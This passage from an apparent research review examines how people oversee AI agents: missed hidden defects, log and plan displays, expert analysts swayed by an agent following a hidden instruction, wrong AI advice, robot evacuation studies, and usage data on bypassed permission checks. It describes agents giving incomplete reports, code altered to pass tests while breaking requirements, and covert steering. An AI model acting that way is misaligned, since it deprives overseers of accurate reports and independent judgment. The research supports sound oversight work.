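When people supervised the agent, they said they had not noticed a manipulation 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked or the tab it had opened. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and realised the bags might be too small. The split screen added to the problem. Eight people described switching back and forth between the plan and the video, and 13 had to guess why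 the agent had made a choice.

Some of this narrowing may come from the experiment itself, because a recording shows only the agent's path, while a user with a live browser can scroll to the other products. Even so, the accounts fit Endsley and Kiris's older finding that people understand a situation less well when they are given an answer than when they work it out.

### Finished code that passes its tests

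Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people check an agent's finished work. Each of 36 programmers used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it failed the supplied tests, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a hidden defect that the tests did not cover. The instructions explained that the tests checked only basic functionality.

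Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). The rate ranged from 1 of 12 to 9 of 12 depending on the task, so a different set of defects could have given a very different average.

In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Participants could find the mistake only by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it. The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks.

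| Step reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop is between the first two rows. Participants did check, but in many tasks they only reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. A reminder to check the work would therefore have helped little, but a hint about which requirement the tests had missed might have helped a lot. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers outside the laboratory also treat passed tests as a guarantee.

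Feedback may help people fix hidden defects. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did not check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they recognised more of the defects those checks exposed. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

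Participants also seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

This result needs a lot of caution, because the 11 tasks came from only six people. The drop to 9% is also odd. Participants fixed about 39% of hidden defects that came before the visible failure, and performance should return to roughly that level if the effect of a failure simply wore off. The gap between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the six people may have been worse at finding defects. The 50% rate straight after a failure is also not far above 39%. A short-lived effect would fit the older research on trust, but this experiment is only weak evidence for it.

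### Feeling careful and catching errors

Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had found the defect. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence in the first round was 4.12 for misses and 4.30 for successes, and it hardly changed after they saw their results.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for tasks in which they fixed the hidden defect and 3.49 for those in which they missed it. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, for the task with the defect they fixed. The ratings were not useful for comparing people, because those who generally gave high ratings did not check more than those who gave low ones. It would be worth an employer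 acting on a worker's report of having checked less carefully than usual, but not on a worker's assurance that the work is fine.

Typing and cursor speed also did not distinguish people who fixed the defect from those who missed it, and gaze and heart rate were not reliable indicators either. People who fixed the defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8, though part of that difference must be the time needed to repair the code.

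Python skill mattered more than familiarity with AI agents. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but those groups had only six and seven people, so the exact rates are unreliable. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest.

### Action logs that help and action logs that reassure

An agent's full log contains most of what a user needs to find an error, but few people want to read it, so designers shorten or rearrange it. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three summaries of a finished task on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. In their third study, they built the best summary into the full log and tested the combination on 12 new people. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 regular users of AI agents review completed runs with or without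 a graph of what the agent had done.

| Study | Display | Errors people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Flowchart of the agent's main actions | 9 of 23 |
| | Written summary with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 |
| | List of requirements met and assumptions made | 15 of 23 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Ordinary log | 13 of 24 |
| | Log linked to requirements and assumptions | 13 of 24 |
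| Wu and colleagues | Chat with progress list and final output | 7 of 23 |
| | The same, plus a workflow graph | 15 of 23 |

Rates from different studies are not comparable because the tasks differed. The second study also used different tasks for each summary, so its ranking of the summaries might reflect which errors were easier to find. The third study's comparison is fairer because it balanced the tasks across the two displays.

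The linked display in that third study showed green ticks for requirements the agent had met, question marks for those it could not confirm and crosses for those it had contradicted. Below these it listed the agent's assumptions, and each entry linked to the relevant line of the log and screenshot. The researchers reported the display's effects as Hedges' *g*, which gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual results vary) and corrects for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

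People who correctly found an error took 230 seconds on average with the linked display and 271 with the ordinary log. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is two thirds of a standard deviation, or *g* = −0.65 after the correction (negative values mean less time). The confidence interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference.

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (*g* = 0.18), a difference of two judgments out of 48 per display. The published averages imply that people caught the same number of errors with both displays, and that the two additional correct judgments came from accepting correct results that people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary log.

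When people missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong answer with the linked display, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64 (*g* = 0.85). The estimated effect is large, but it rests on 11 missed errors per display, and its interval runs from almost zero to 1.88. The direction is still worrying, because the linked display did not help people find more of the errors.

The ticks may be the cause, because the researchers prepared the display by hand and followed the agent's log even where it was wrong. A requirement that the agent falsely reported as met therefore got a tick. An automatic version could easily make the same mistake. The experiment may also understate what the display can do, because participants could use the web freely and many repeated the task themselves. Several said they would not do this in everyday life.

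When participants accepted a wrong result, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which explains why the flowchart did badly. An agent can visit the right website, open the right page and still copy the wrong price, and a chart of its main actions would look the same as if it had copied the right one.

Wu and colleagues got much better results with a graph, partly because users could open each step and inspect its input and output data. Their four tasks also show which errors a graph exposes.

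| Error in the completed run | Recognised with chat only | Recognised with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of news articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books never reached their own spreadsheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent did not filter out customer reviews it had already stored | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a job applicant's fictional location as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

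A user can easily spot a missing spreadsheet because the graph lacks a branch, but can't detect a wrong judgment about a job applicant's location from the graph's shape, because that error happens inside a single step. On the Oslo trip, a user could see from the graph that the agent never opened the baggage page, but the graph would be little help if the agent had opened the page and misread it.

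How people checked mattered too. Those who looked only at the final output recognised the error in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet and assumed the job was done. Those who compared sources, such as the original request and the output, recognised it in 17 of 23. People chose how to check, so careful people may have been more likely both to compare sources and to succeed anyway. But nobody looked only at the output when they had the graph.

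Every run contained an error, so Wu and colleagues could not measure false alarms, and a participant who called every run a failure would have had a perfect score. But the graph also raised the share of factual questions about the agent's actions that participants answered correctly from 57% to 82%, so suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole gain in error detection. The test still needs to be repeated with some correct runs.

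### Plans that look plausible

A plan lets the user object before the agent acts. In the largest experiment on this, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 participants used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers studied what happened when users took part in each stage.

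The agent worked well when the plan was good and users were involved where necessary during execution. But users easily trusted a plan too much when it only seemed plausible. Flowcharts have a similar problem, and so did the plan for the Oslo trip, which looked sensible but left out the fare conditions.

A better format can make people engage with a plan in more detail. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) compared the built-in plan modes of Claude Code and Codex with a structured plan. The structured plan separates assumptions backed by evidence in the code from those the agent merely asserts, lists the alternatives the agent rejected, and gives the tests each phase must pass. Sixteen people with software experience, most of them professional developers, planned one new feature with each kind of plan.

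With the structured plan, participants asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6 times in the ordinary plan mode. They corrected or added required behaviour 15 times versus 7. Reviewing and revising the plan took 18.0 minutes on average versus 8.2.

They also felt more in control and more willing to let the agent proceed, and 15 of 16 said the structured plan helped them better understand what the agent would do. Feeling that they understood more is not evidence that they did. A three-question quiz found no significant difference in what they knew, though a quiz that short could miss a real improvement.

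The implementation results were more encouraging. Felder and colleagues had the agents implement all the accepted plans and checked whether they followed the requests participants had added. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests in the structured plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. Most of the neglected requests in the ordinary plans were for tests, checks or staged delivery. The structured workflow also included instructions for the agent to run each test and attach the result, which probably explains part of the difference.

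All 32 implementations passed the researchers' own tests of the required behaviour, and nobody planted errors in the plans, so the experiment can't show whether people would catch a bad assumption more often. It does show that a plan format can get people to ask for tests, which can catch errors even if the people who asked for them never look at the code.

### When the agent's own report is incomplete

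Most of these displays depend on the agent's account of its work, which can be wrong, as in the failed pizza order, or incomplete. An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because the user has no claim to check against the facts. If the airline's baggage page failed to load and the agent reported only "Return flight booked, 380 euros", the report would be accurate, but the user wouldn't learn about the failure from it.

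Assumptions cause a similar problem even when nothing has gone wrong. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name can ask a question in Codex and continue with work that does not depend on the answer. If the user does not reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but holds off on consequential decisions. This reduces interruptions, but the user then needs to find out which assumptions the agent made. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues praised the list of assumptions, and one preferred the requirements display because it was the only one of the three summaries that showed what the agent could not find. Such a list is based on a log, so it will miss any assumptions the log does not record.

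One remedy is to build the display from the software's records rather than the agent's written account. Wu and colleagues tested a graph that starts from the agent's recorded tool calls, so a step that never happened has no box. A language model still assembles the graph and could make mistakes.

Another approach is to have a second model look for decisions that the agent did not mention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models in this role. For one set of tasks, they changed programs so that they still passed the existing tests but no longer did what their documentation described, for example by giving credit for similar answers where only exact matches should count. The monitor had to find each change and point to the evidence. Most models did better when software first grouped the scattered evidence by what the program or agent had done.

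Sun and colleagues did not run a controlled experiment on whether people then make better decisions. The green ticks are a reason to run one. A list of five flagged decisions, each with a link to its source, could easily persuade a user that no other decisions need checking.

### When to ask the user to check

When users should check an agent's work is a separate problem from how that work is displayed. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) points out that controls such as a stop button give no guidance on when to look. Frequent confirmations interrupt the user, while a single check at the end lets errors build up.

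Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and makes one error at a random point, which makes all its later work useless. If the user checks only at the end, the agent wastes about ten steps on average. Adding a check halfway reduces this to about five, and adding two more, so that the user checks every five steps, reduces it only to about two and a half. A few checks therefore bring most of the benefit, provided that each one would catch the error; the programmers who reran the same example would have learned nothing from a third run.

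The content of a checkpoint therefore matters at least as much as its timing. People who supervised Operator wanted it to pause when there was a real choice to make, and one asked to see the top three options instead of a single decision. That would turn the approver into a consultant and counteract the narrowing of attention, since the alternatives would be on the screen. None of these experiments counted the errors people caught to compare checkpoints that offer options with those that present a single decision.

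For the Oslo trip, this kind of checkpoint would come after the agent has found fares and before it enters any passenger details. It would show three flights with the price of a suitcase included, taken from the airline's own page, and mark any baggage price the agent could not find. The traveller could then notice the forgotten suitcase without first suspecting that something was wrong.

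## Experiments on following a machine's judgment or directions

If an agent shows a traveller three flights and says the morning one looks best, the traveller may simply accept that suggestion, and then showing the other options doesn't help. Several experiments have measured how strongly people follow a machine's judgment by making its advice random, wrong or dangerous. In most of them, the majority followed it. When this amounts to over-trust is less clear, because in the most relevant experiment neither option was wrong.

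### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In October 2026 the company published a randomised trial of this assumption, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professionals in causal inference to analyse data with Claude Code. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates what a programme or treatment causes. Each participant spent about an hour estimating the effect of an advisory programme on farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to extend the programme or end it.

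The task contained five decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels, with adjustments | Compare how much they changed over time |
| Which farms to cover | The full membership | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
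| How to weight them | By production | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the programme | Extend it |

In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent had a hidden instruction to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

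On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's side, which was set by a coin flip, 86% of the time. This figure overstates the agent's influence, because someone who ignored the agent would still have matched it half the time. A better measure is the difference the agent's position made: participants chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody deliberately chose against the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of these choices, and participants would have made the other 28% the same way regardless.

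| What the agent's preference affected | Effect in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The four analytical decisions | +72 | Below 0.001 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 | Below 0.001 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the agent's preference made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the last two results are compatible with no effect.

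The 53-point effect casts doubt on the simple safeguard of having experts form their own view before they hear the agent's. Participants who had already taken a side often switched when the agent favoured the other one. People might be less likely to abandon a view they had written down with reasons than one they had mentioned in passing.

The analysts probably did not keep control of what mattered most, even though the effect on the final recommendation was weak. In an analysis not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted each final recommendation using only the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mainly through the choices that produced the estimate, so a manager who asked an analyst only "Are you sure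 we should end the programme?" would be asking after most of that influence had occurred.

The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result, and it does this less well once data are coming in. I doubt the late registration matters here, because a 72-point effect is too large for a favourable choice of analysis to explain much of it.

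The artificial task is a bigger limitation. The farms were fictional, so no participant had worked with them. An analyst who had advised a real cooperative for years might know whether its members care more about yield or costs, and would have more reason to resist the AI's arguments. The trial also can't show how much of the effect is specific to AI. A respected human colleague who made the same arguments might have persuaded nearly as many people.

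### What the analysts said afterwards

Afterwards, participants correctly recalled most of what they had decided, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

These figures don't fully support the claim in Cornelißen's title that the experts followed the agent without noticing. Someone who has to explain why they measured yield per hectare will naturally give the reason and leave out who suggested it. If the agent's argument convinced them, it is now their reason too. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Researchers could find out by asking each participant for the best case against their choice, since someone who had weighed both options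 should be able to give one.

Whoever receives the analysis cannot tell the two possibilities apart, because neither leaves a trace in the written explanation. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Asking experts directly may not work either. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses and asked estate agents and students to value the houses. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and most of the estate agents denied it. Comparing the AI agent's log with the expert's final choices would be more informative than asking people what influenced them.

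### What is lost when neither option is wrong

These decisions don't count as over-reliance under the usual definition, because there was no error to accept. They aren't a problem under the earlier cost model either, because when two options are equally good, a user loses nothing by taking the agent's choice and wastes time by checking it. A traveller to Oslo who lets the agent pick the nine o'clock flight over the ten o'clock one loses very little.

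The analysts' choices had more serious consequences because together they largely determined whether the farms would keep their programme. If a farmer lost it, a competent analyst would have made only part of that decision.

One loss is authorship, which bears on human autonomy. Turner, a data scientist, wants to be able to explain why his choices fit the research question, and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives, before he puts his name on an analysis. This seems the right standard to me. An analyst who takes an agent's suggestion can still be the author if they have considered the other option, but an agent that gives the case for only one option makes them less likely to do so. Turner thinks a carefully written file of standing instructions could get an agent to state its choices and explain why the analyst might choose differently. Repeating the trial with such a file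 would be an easy way to test this.

The loss of variety in judgment may matter more. The coin flips spread the participants across both options, but ordinary agents don't choose their preferences at random, so teams that use the same model are probably nudged towards much the same options. Suppose that, without an agent, 100 teams would split evenly and independently on each of the four analytical decisions. About six teams would then choose any given one of the 16 possible combinations. If the same agent nudged every team towards the same options, and 86% followed it on each decision, about 55 teams would run an identical analysis. A reader who saw 55 teams agree would probably take this as strong evidence, although most of the agreement would come from one model.

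Using different agents might preserve some of the variety. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex data to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The researchers ran each agent 20 times with an ordinary prompt and 20 times with a prompt to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The second prompt led the agents to change different modelling decisions, and their changes were almost uncorrelated (−0.06). It also changed Claude Code's verdicts but not its estimates, so a team that read only the verdicts could misjudge the evidence. The agents worked without human analysts, who might have added or removed variety.

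The third thing lost is an independent check. If an expert's choices mostly follow the agent's, a company that has the expert approve the agent's analysis gets little more than one opinion, though it may think it has two. This is more worrying when the agent's preference serves someone else. In the trial the preference came from a hidden instruction, and a business that wrote an agent's instructions could use the same method to favour its own products. The experts' explanations would give little sign of the influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues also worry about AI safety research, where the agent's preferences could influence studies of the agent itself.

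A company could have a second analyst make just the four methodological choices without seeing the agent's suggestions, then look into any differences. Taking the agent away from everyone would be a poor solution, because analysts working alone make mistakes that an agent might prevent.

### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

When questions have a right answer, researchers can count the errors that people accept. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon. They could always decline to answer. Some also received advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model tended to get wrong, so its advice was almost always incorrect.

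The table shows how often people declined to answer when no money was at stake.

| Experiment | How people received the advice | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | On request, from the live model | 36% | 6% |
| 1b (310 people) | On request, from stored answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2 (812 people) | On request, from stored answers | 17% | 1% |
| 3 (843 people) | On request, from stored answers | 32% | 2% |
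| 4 (853 people) | Automatically, from stored answers | 35% | 1% |

People with AI answered more questions than people without it, but got fewer right. Across the last three experiments, again with no money at stake, they answered 9.2% correctly, compared with 27.5% without AI. The AI's advice must therefore have replaced some answers people would have got right on their own. In the second experiment, where participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, the average was 75.9 with AI and 29.6 without.

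The researchers also tested whether money would make people more careful. In the last three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the third experiment, the researchers reminded them of this before every question.

| Third experiment | No money at stake | Ten cents at stake |
|---|---|---|
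| Declined, without AI | 32% | 41% |
| Declined, with AI | 2% | 8% |
| Correct, without AI | 28% | 27% |
| Correct, with AI | 11% | 16% |
| Requests for advice, out of six | 5.27 | 4.53 |

Financial incentives helped somewhat, as people asked for advice less often and followed it less, which shows that they could use their own judgment when they had a reason to. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that incentives would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but none of the three experiments supported this. Even with incentives, most of the damage remained. Based on the averages in the table, a participant without AI would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions, and one with AI about 36 cents.

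Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following advice this bad cannot be sensible delegation. The results support that, but the judgment is a little unfair to the participants, who had no obvious way of knowing how bad the advice was. Language models are often right about films. Three better-known models that the researchers tested on the same six questions all failed the hardest one but often got the others right. A participant who trusted the assistant because similar ones had been reliable was over-trusting this one, but was not necessarily foolish. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct.

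The measure is also a problem because the researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining, along with explicit statements of ignorance. Some people without AI may have left a question blank because they couldn't be bothered, while people with AI had an answer ready to copy. This could explain part of the gap in the first two experiments. It fits the third less well, because people without AI declined more often when they had money to lose.

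For someone supervising an agent, the equivalent of "I don't know" is "I can't tell whether this is safe". A third button on permission prompts, to ask for more information or refer the request to a colleague, would let supervisors express this doubt, though these experiments suggest that they might rarely press it when the agent sounds sure.

### Following a robot towards danger

In 2016 Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would follow a guide robot in what seemed to be a real fire. The robot first guided each participant in a calm setting, and half of them saw it navigate badly. Minutes later the researchers set off a fire alarm and filled the area with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot. Wagner told the Georgia Tech Research Institute (2016) that people seem to think such robots know more than they really do and never make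 mistakes.

All 26 participants followed the robot, but only 13 of them had seen it fail. With a sample that small, the true share of such people who would refuse to follow it could be as high as 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Even then, a large majority would follow a robot they had good reason to doubt.

The result surprised the researchers because people in their earlier virtual experiments had not followed a faulty robot. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may increase over-trust, perhaps because frightened people are glad to hand over responsibility. It adds that some participants followed the robot even when they noticed it was going the wrong way.

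A larger virtual-reality study from the University of California, Merced weakens the explanation about real danger. The Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (December 2026) reported that nearly three in five participants had followed a robot that lost its way and admitted its mistakes. These participants were in no physical danger, so such danger isn't necessary for this behaviour, though a convincing impression of it may be.

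*화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers built a virtual copy of their own laboratory, down to a red stapler on a desk, and put about 300 students through a simulated fire or shooting. In the fire, participants smelled smoke from a device around their necks and felt hot air from a heater. In the shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass. Before the emergency, a robot took two wrong turns and admitted both. When it then announced the emergency and told participants to follow it, 59% walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire.

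Of the participants with a humanoid robot, 69% followed, compared with 49% of those with a less human-looking one. The overall figure of 59% is midway between these, which suggests the groups were similar in size. With about 150 people in each, the true difference is probably between 9 and 31 percentage points. Participants who already liked robots were also more likely to follow.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same laboratory, found a smaller effect of appearance. Participants decided whether figures in images were enemy fighters or civilians, then heard a robot's answer, which was random. UC Merced (2024) reported that about two thirds of participants changed their minds when the robot disagreed, although the researchers had told them that its abilities were limited and that it could be wrong.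 Participants trusted the most human-like robot only modestly more than the least human-like one.

Human-like robots can also lose trust faster. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) found that people grew more suspicious of a humanoid that made errors, especially if it was an expressive conversation partner. This need not contradict the evacuation results, because someone who has seen a robot make errors may doubt it and still follow it when a fire alarm sounds.

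When the robot in the Merced study shut down, every participant immediately fled to safety or hid. Hong takes this as a sign that they weren't treating the emergency as a game. An earlier paper on virtual emergencies, *Investigating human robot overtrust during crises* (2023), likewise found that participants took a simulated shooting seriously and behaved much as people had in physical experiments. The shutdown result also shows that participants could find safety on their own, but it doesn't prove that they had followed the robot because they trusted it. A student in an experiment may assume that the task is to follow the guide and that it ends when the guide switches off.

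People may also follow a robot out of politeness. In a low-stakes game in *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, players could take a visible brick of the highest possible value, but in about 30% of cases they took a hidden one that a humanoid robot had pointed to. The researchers attribute this to over-trust but note that the players may have been trying to be kind. An evacuation experiment with a human guide who made the same two mistakes would help to separate trust in robots from a general willingness to follow directions.

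People can also rely on a robot too much by staying where they are. UC Merced describes another experiment in which more than half of participants delayed leaving because a robot had told them to stay. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns that people might wait for a rescue robot to arrive before they start to leave.

### From advice to agents that act unasked

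In most of these experiments, the machine's errors had an effect only if the participant acted on them, for example by typing the wrong colour or walking towards the fire. A browser agent that is allowed to act can carry out an error unless the user stops it, so the same degree of deference could let more errors through. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared a machine that advises with one that acts.

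The fourth film experiment comes closest to the "unasked" part. The advice appeared whether or not people wanted it, and they were about as unwilling to say "I don't know" as those who had asked for it. With no money at stake, 7% of their answers were correct, compared with 27% without AI. But they could see the question and knew they had to answer it, whereas an agent's user may never find out that there was a question. If the agent silently chooses a fare that doesn't include a suitcase, the traveller hasn't deferred to its judgment in any ordinary sense, because they didn't know it had made one.

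The analyst trial is the best guide to professional work with agents because the participants used a real coding agent that ran the analysis and argued for particular choices. It probably understates the problem in one respect, because the researchers built the task around five decisions and made sure that people faced them. In everyday use, an agent might settle the same points in its code and mention only the result.

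The robot studies apply least well to AI agents. Someone approving a payment is rarely in an emergency and can usually stop to think. The robot's physical presence may matter less than it seems, because Holbrook and colleagues found that people trusted a robot on a screen as much as one in front of them. A visible mistake may lower people's trust without changing what they do, particularly under time pressure, and this does seem relevant to agents.

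An experiment could test whether people accept more errors when an agent acts than when it only advises. Researchers would give three groups the same travel bookings with the same planted errors. The agent would recommend a ticket to the first group, ask the second for permission to buy one, and buy one for the third, then report the purchase and allow an hour to cancel. If the third group accepted many more wrong tickets than the first, experiments on advice would underestimate how much people defer to agents.

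## Usage records from deployed agents

Companies that run agents have records of millions of real sessions, but unlike experimenters, they don't know in advance which actions are mistakes. The records show that people delegate more as they gain experience and that many switch off approval prompts. It is harder to tell whether people supervise worse as a result.

### How companies turn sessions into numbers

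An agent's software automatically logs events such as approvals, refusals and presses of the stop button. These events are easy to count but don't show how difficult a task was or whether the user was unhappy with the result. To measure those, a company has a language model classify transcripts using a list of categories, then publishes the totals. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used such classifiers in *The Shift to Agentic AI* to study OpenAI's Codex without reading users' messages.

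When a model is used to identify pushback on a coding agent's work, the results depend on the model's instructions. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) prints the instructions for one such model. Under them, a question that doubts one of the agent's choices counts as pushback, but a request for an explanation does not. "Why did you use that library?" could be either, so the measured rate of pushback depends on how the model classifies many such questions.

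Companies can check some labels against the automatic logs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The logs showed changed lines in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code. Labels such as "a human was involved" are much harder to check.

### What experienced users do differently

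Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the main study of how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops.

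Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise Claude as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop Claude partway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. The study of 400,000 sessions gives this reading some support. Each prompt led to about 12 actions when the user seemed to be an expert at the task and about five when the user seemed to be a novice, so the people who delegate most per prompt are not mainly beginners. But Claude rated users' expertise, partly by how precise their directions were, and precise directions may simply give an agent more to do.

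The same figures are also consistent with a decline in supervision. A user who doesn't approve each action beforehand has to notice a mistake in time to interrupt it. Many interruptions have little to do with mistakes. When Claude sorted 500,000 of them by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had received enough help to continue on their own.

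The switch to auto-approval probably can't explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose the chance of an interruption depended only on whether auto-approval was on, and both kinds of session had the same number of turns. Users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approval and only 1% without it for the average to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approval went from 20% to 40% of sessions. A gap that wide seems unlikely. Experienced users may also watch more closely, or they may give Claude harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges.

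The most experienced users were unusually heavy users and may have been keener to delegate from the start. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people finding a setting they would have preferred on their first day.

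Anthropic found a similar pattern among businesses that build their own agents on its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones. One possible reason is that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Another is that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none, for example when an agent was only analysing a message a person had written. If that mistake is more common on simple tasks, the real gap is smaller than 20 points.

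The February data show that the form of supervision changed, but not whether the new form catches as many errors, because Anthropic did not measure how many errors either group of users missed.

### Permission given in advance

By August, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 61% of its plans. Anthropic also reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

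Users can also write standing rules that approve certain commands in advance. In June, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow far more than users may realise. For example, a rule that allows any command beginning with "python" also allows Python programs that delete files or send them elsewhere.

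Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with the safety checks off.

These shortcuts make the 97% figure harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that users still see. A person who approves everything without looking has good reason to turn the prompts off, and after that their sessions add no approvals to the total. The approval rate could therefore stay flat or fall while people check less.

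The effect of automated review also depends on whether someone used these shortcuts. It removes a human check for someone who used to read every prompt, but adds a check for someone who bypassed permissions and had none. Claude Code suspends the broadest standing rules while automated review is on.

Both companies' figures show that users rarely have to decide anything when review is automated. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 internal Codex actions, 720 needed permission to leave the sandbox. Automated review sent three of these to the user, who would have received all 720 under manual approval.

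### Harm in flagged sessions

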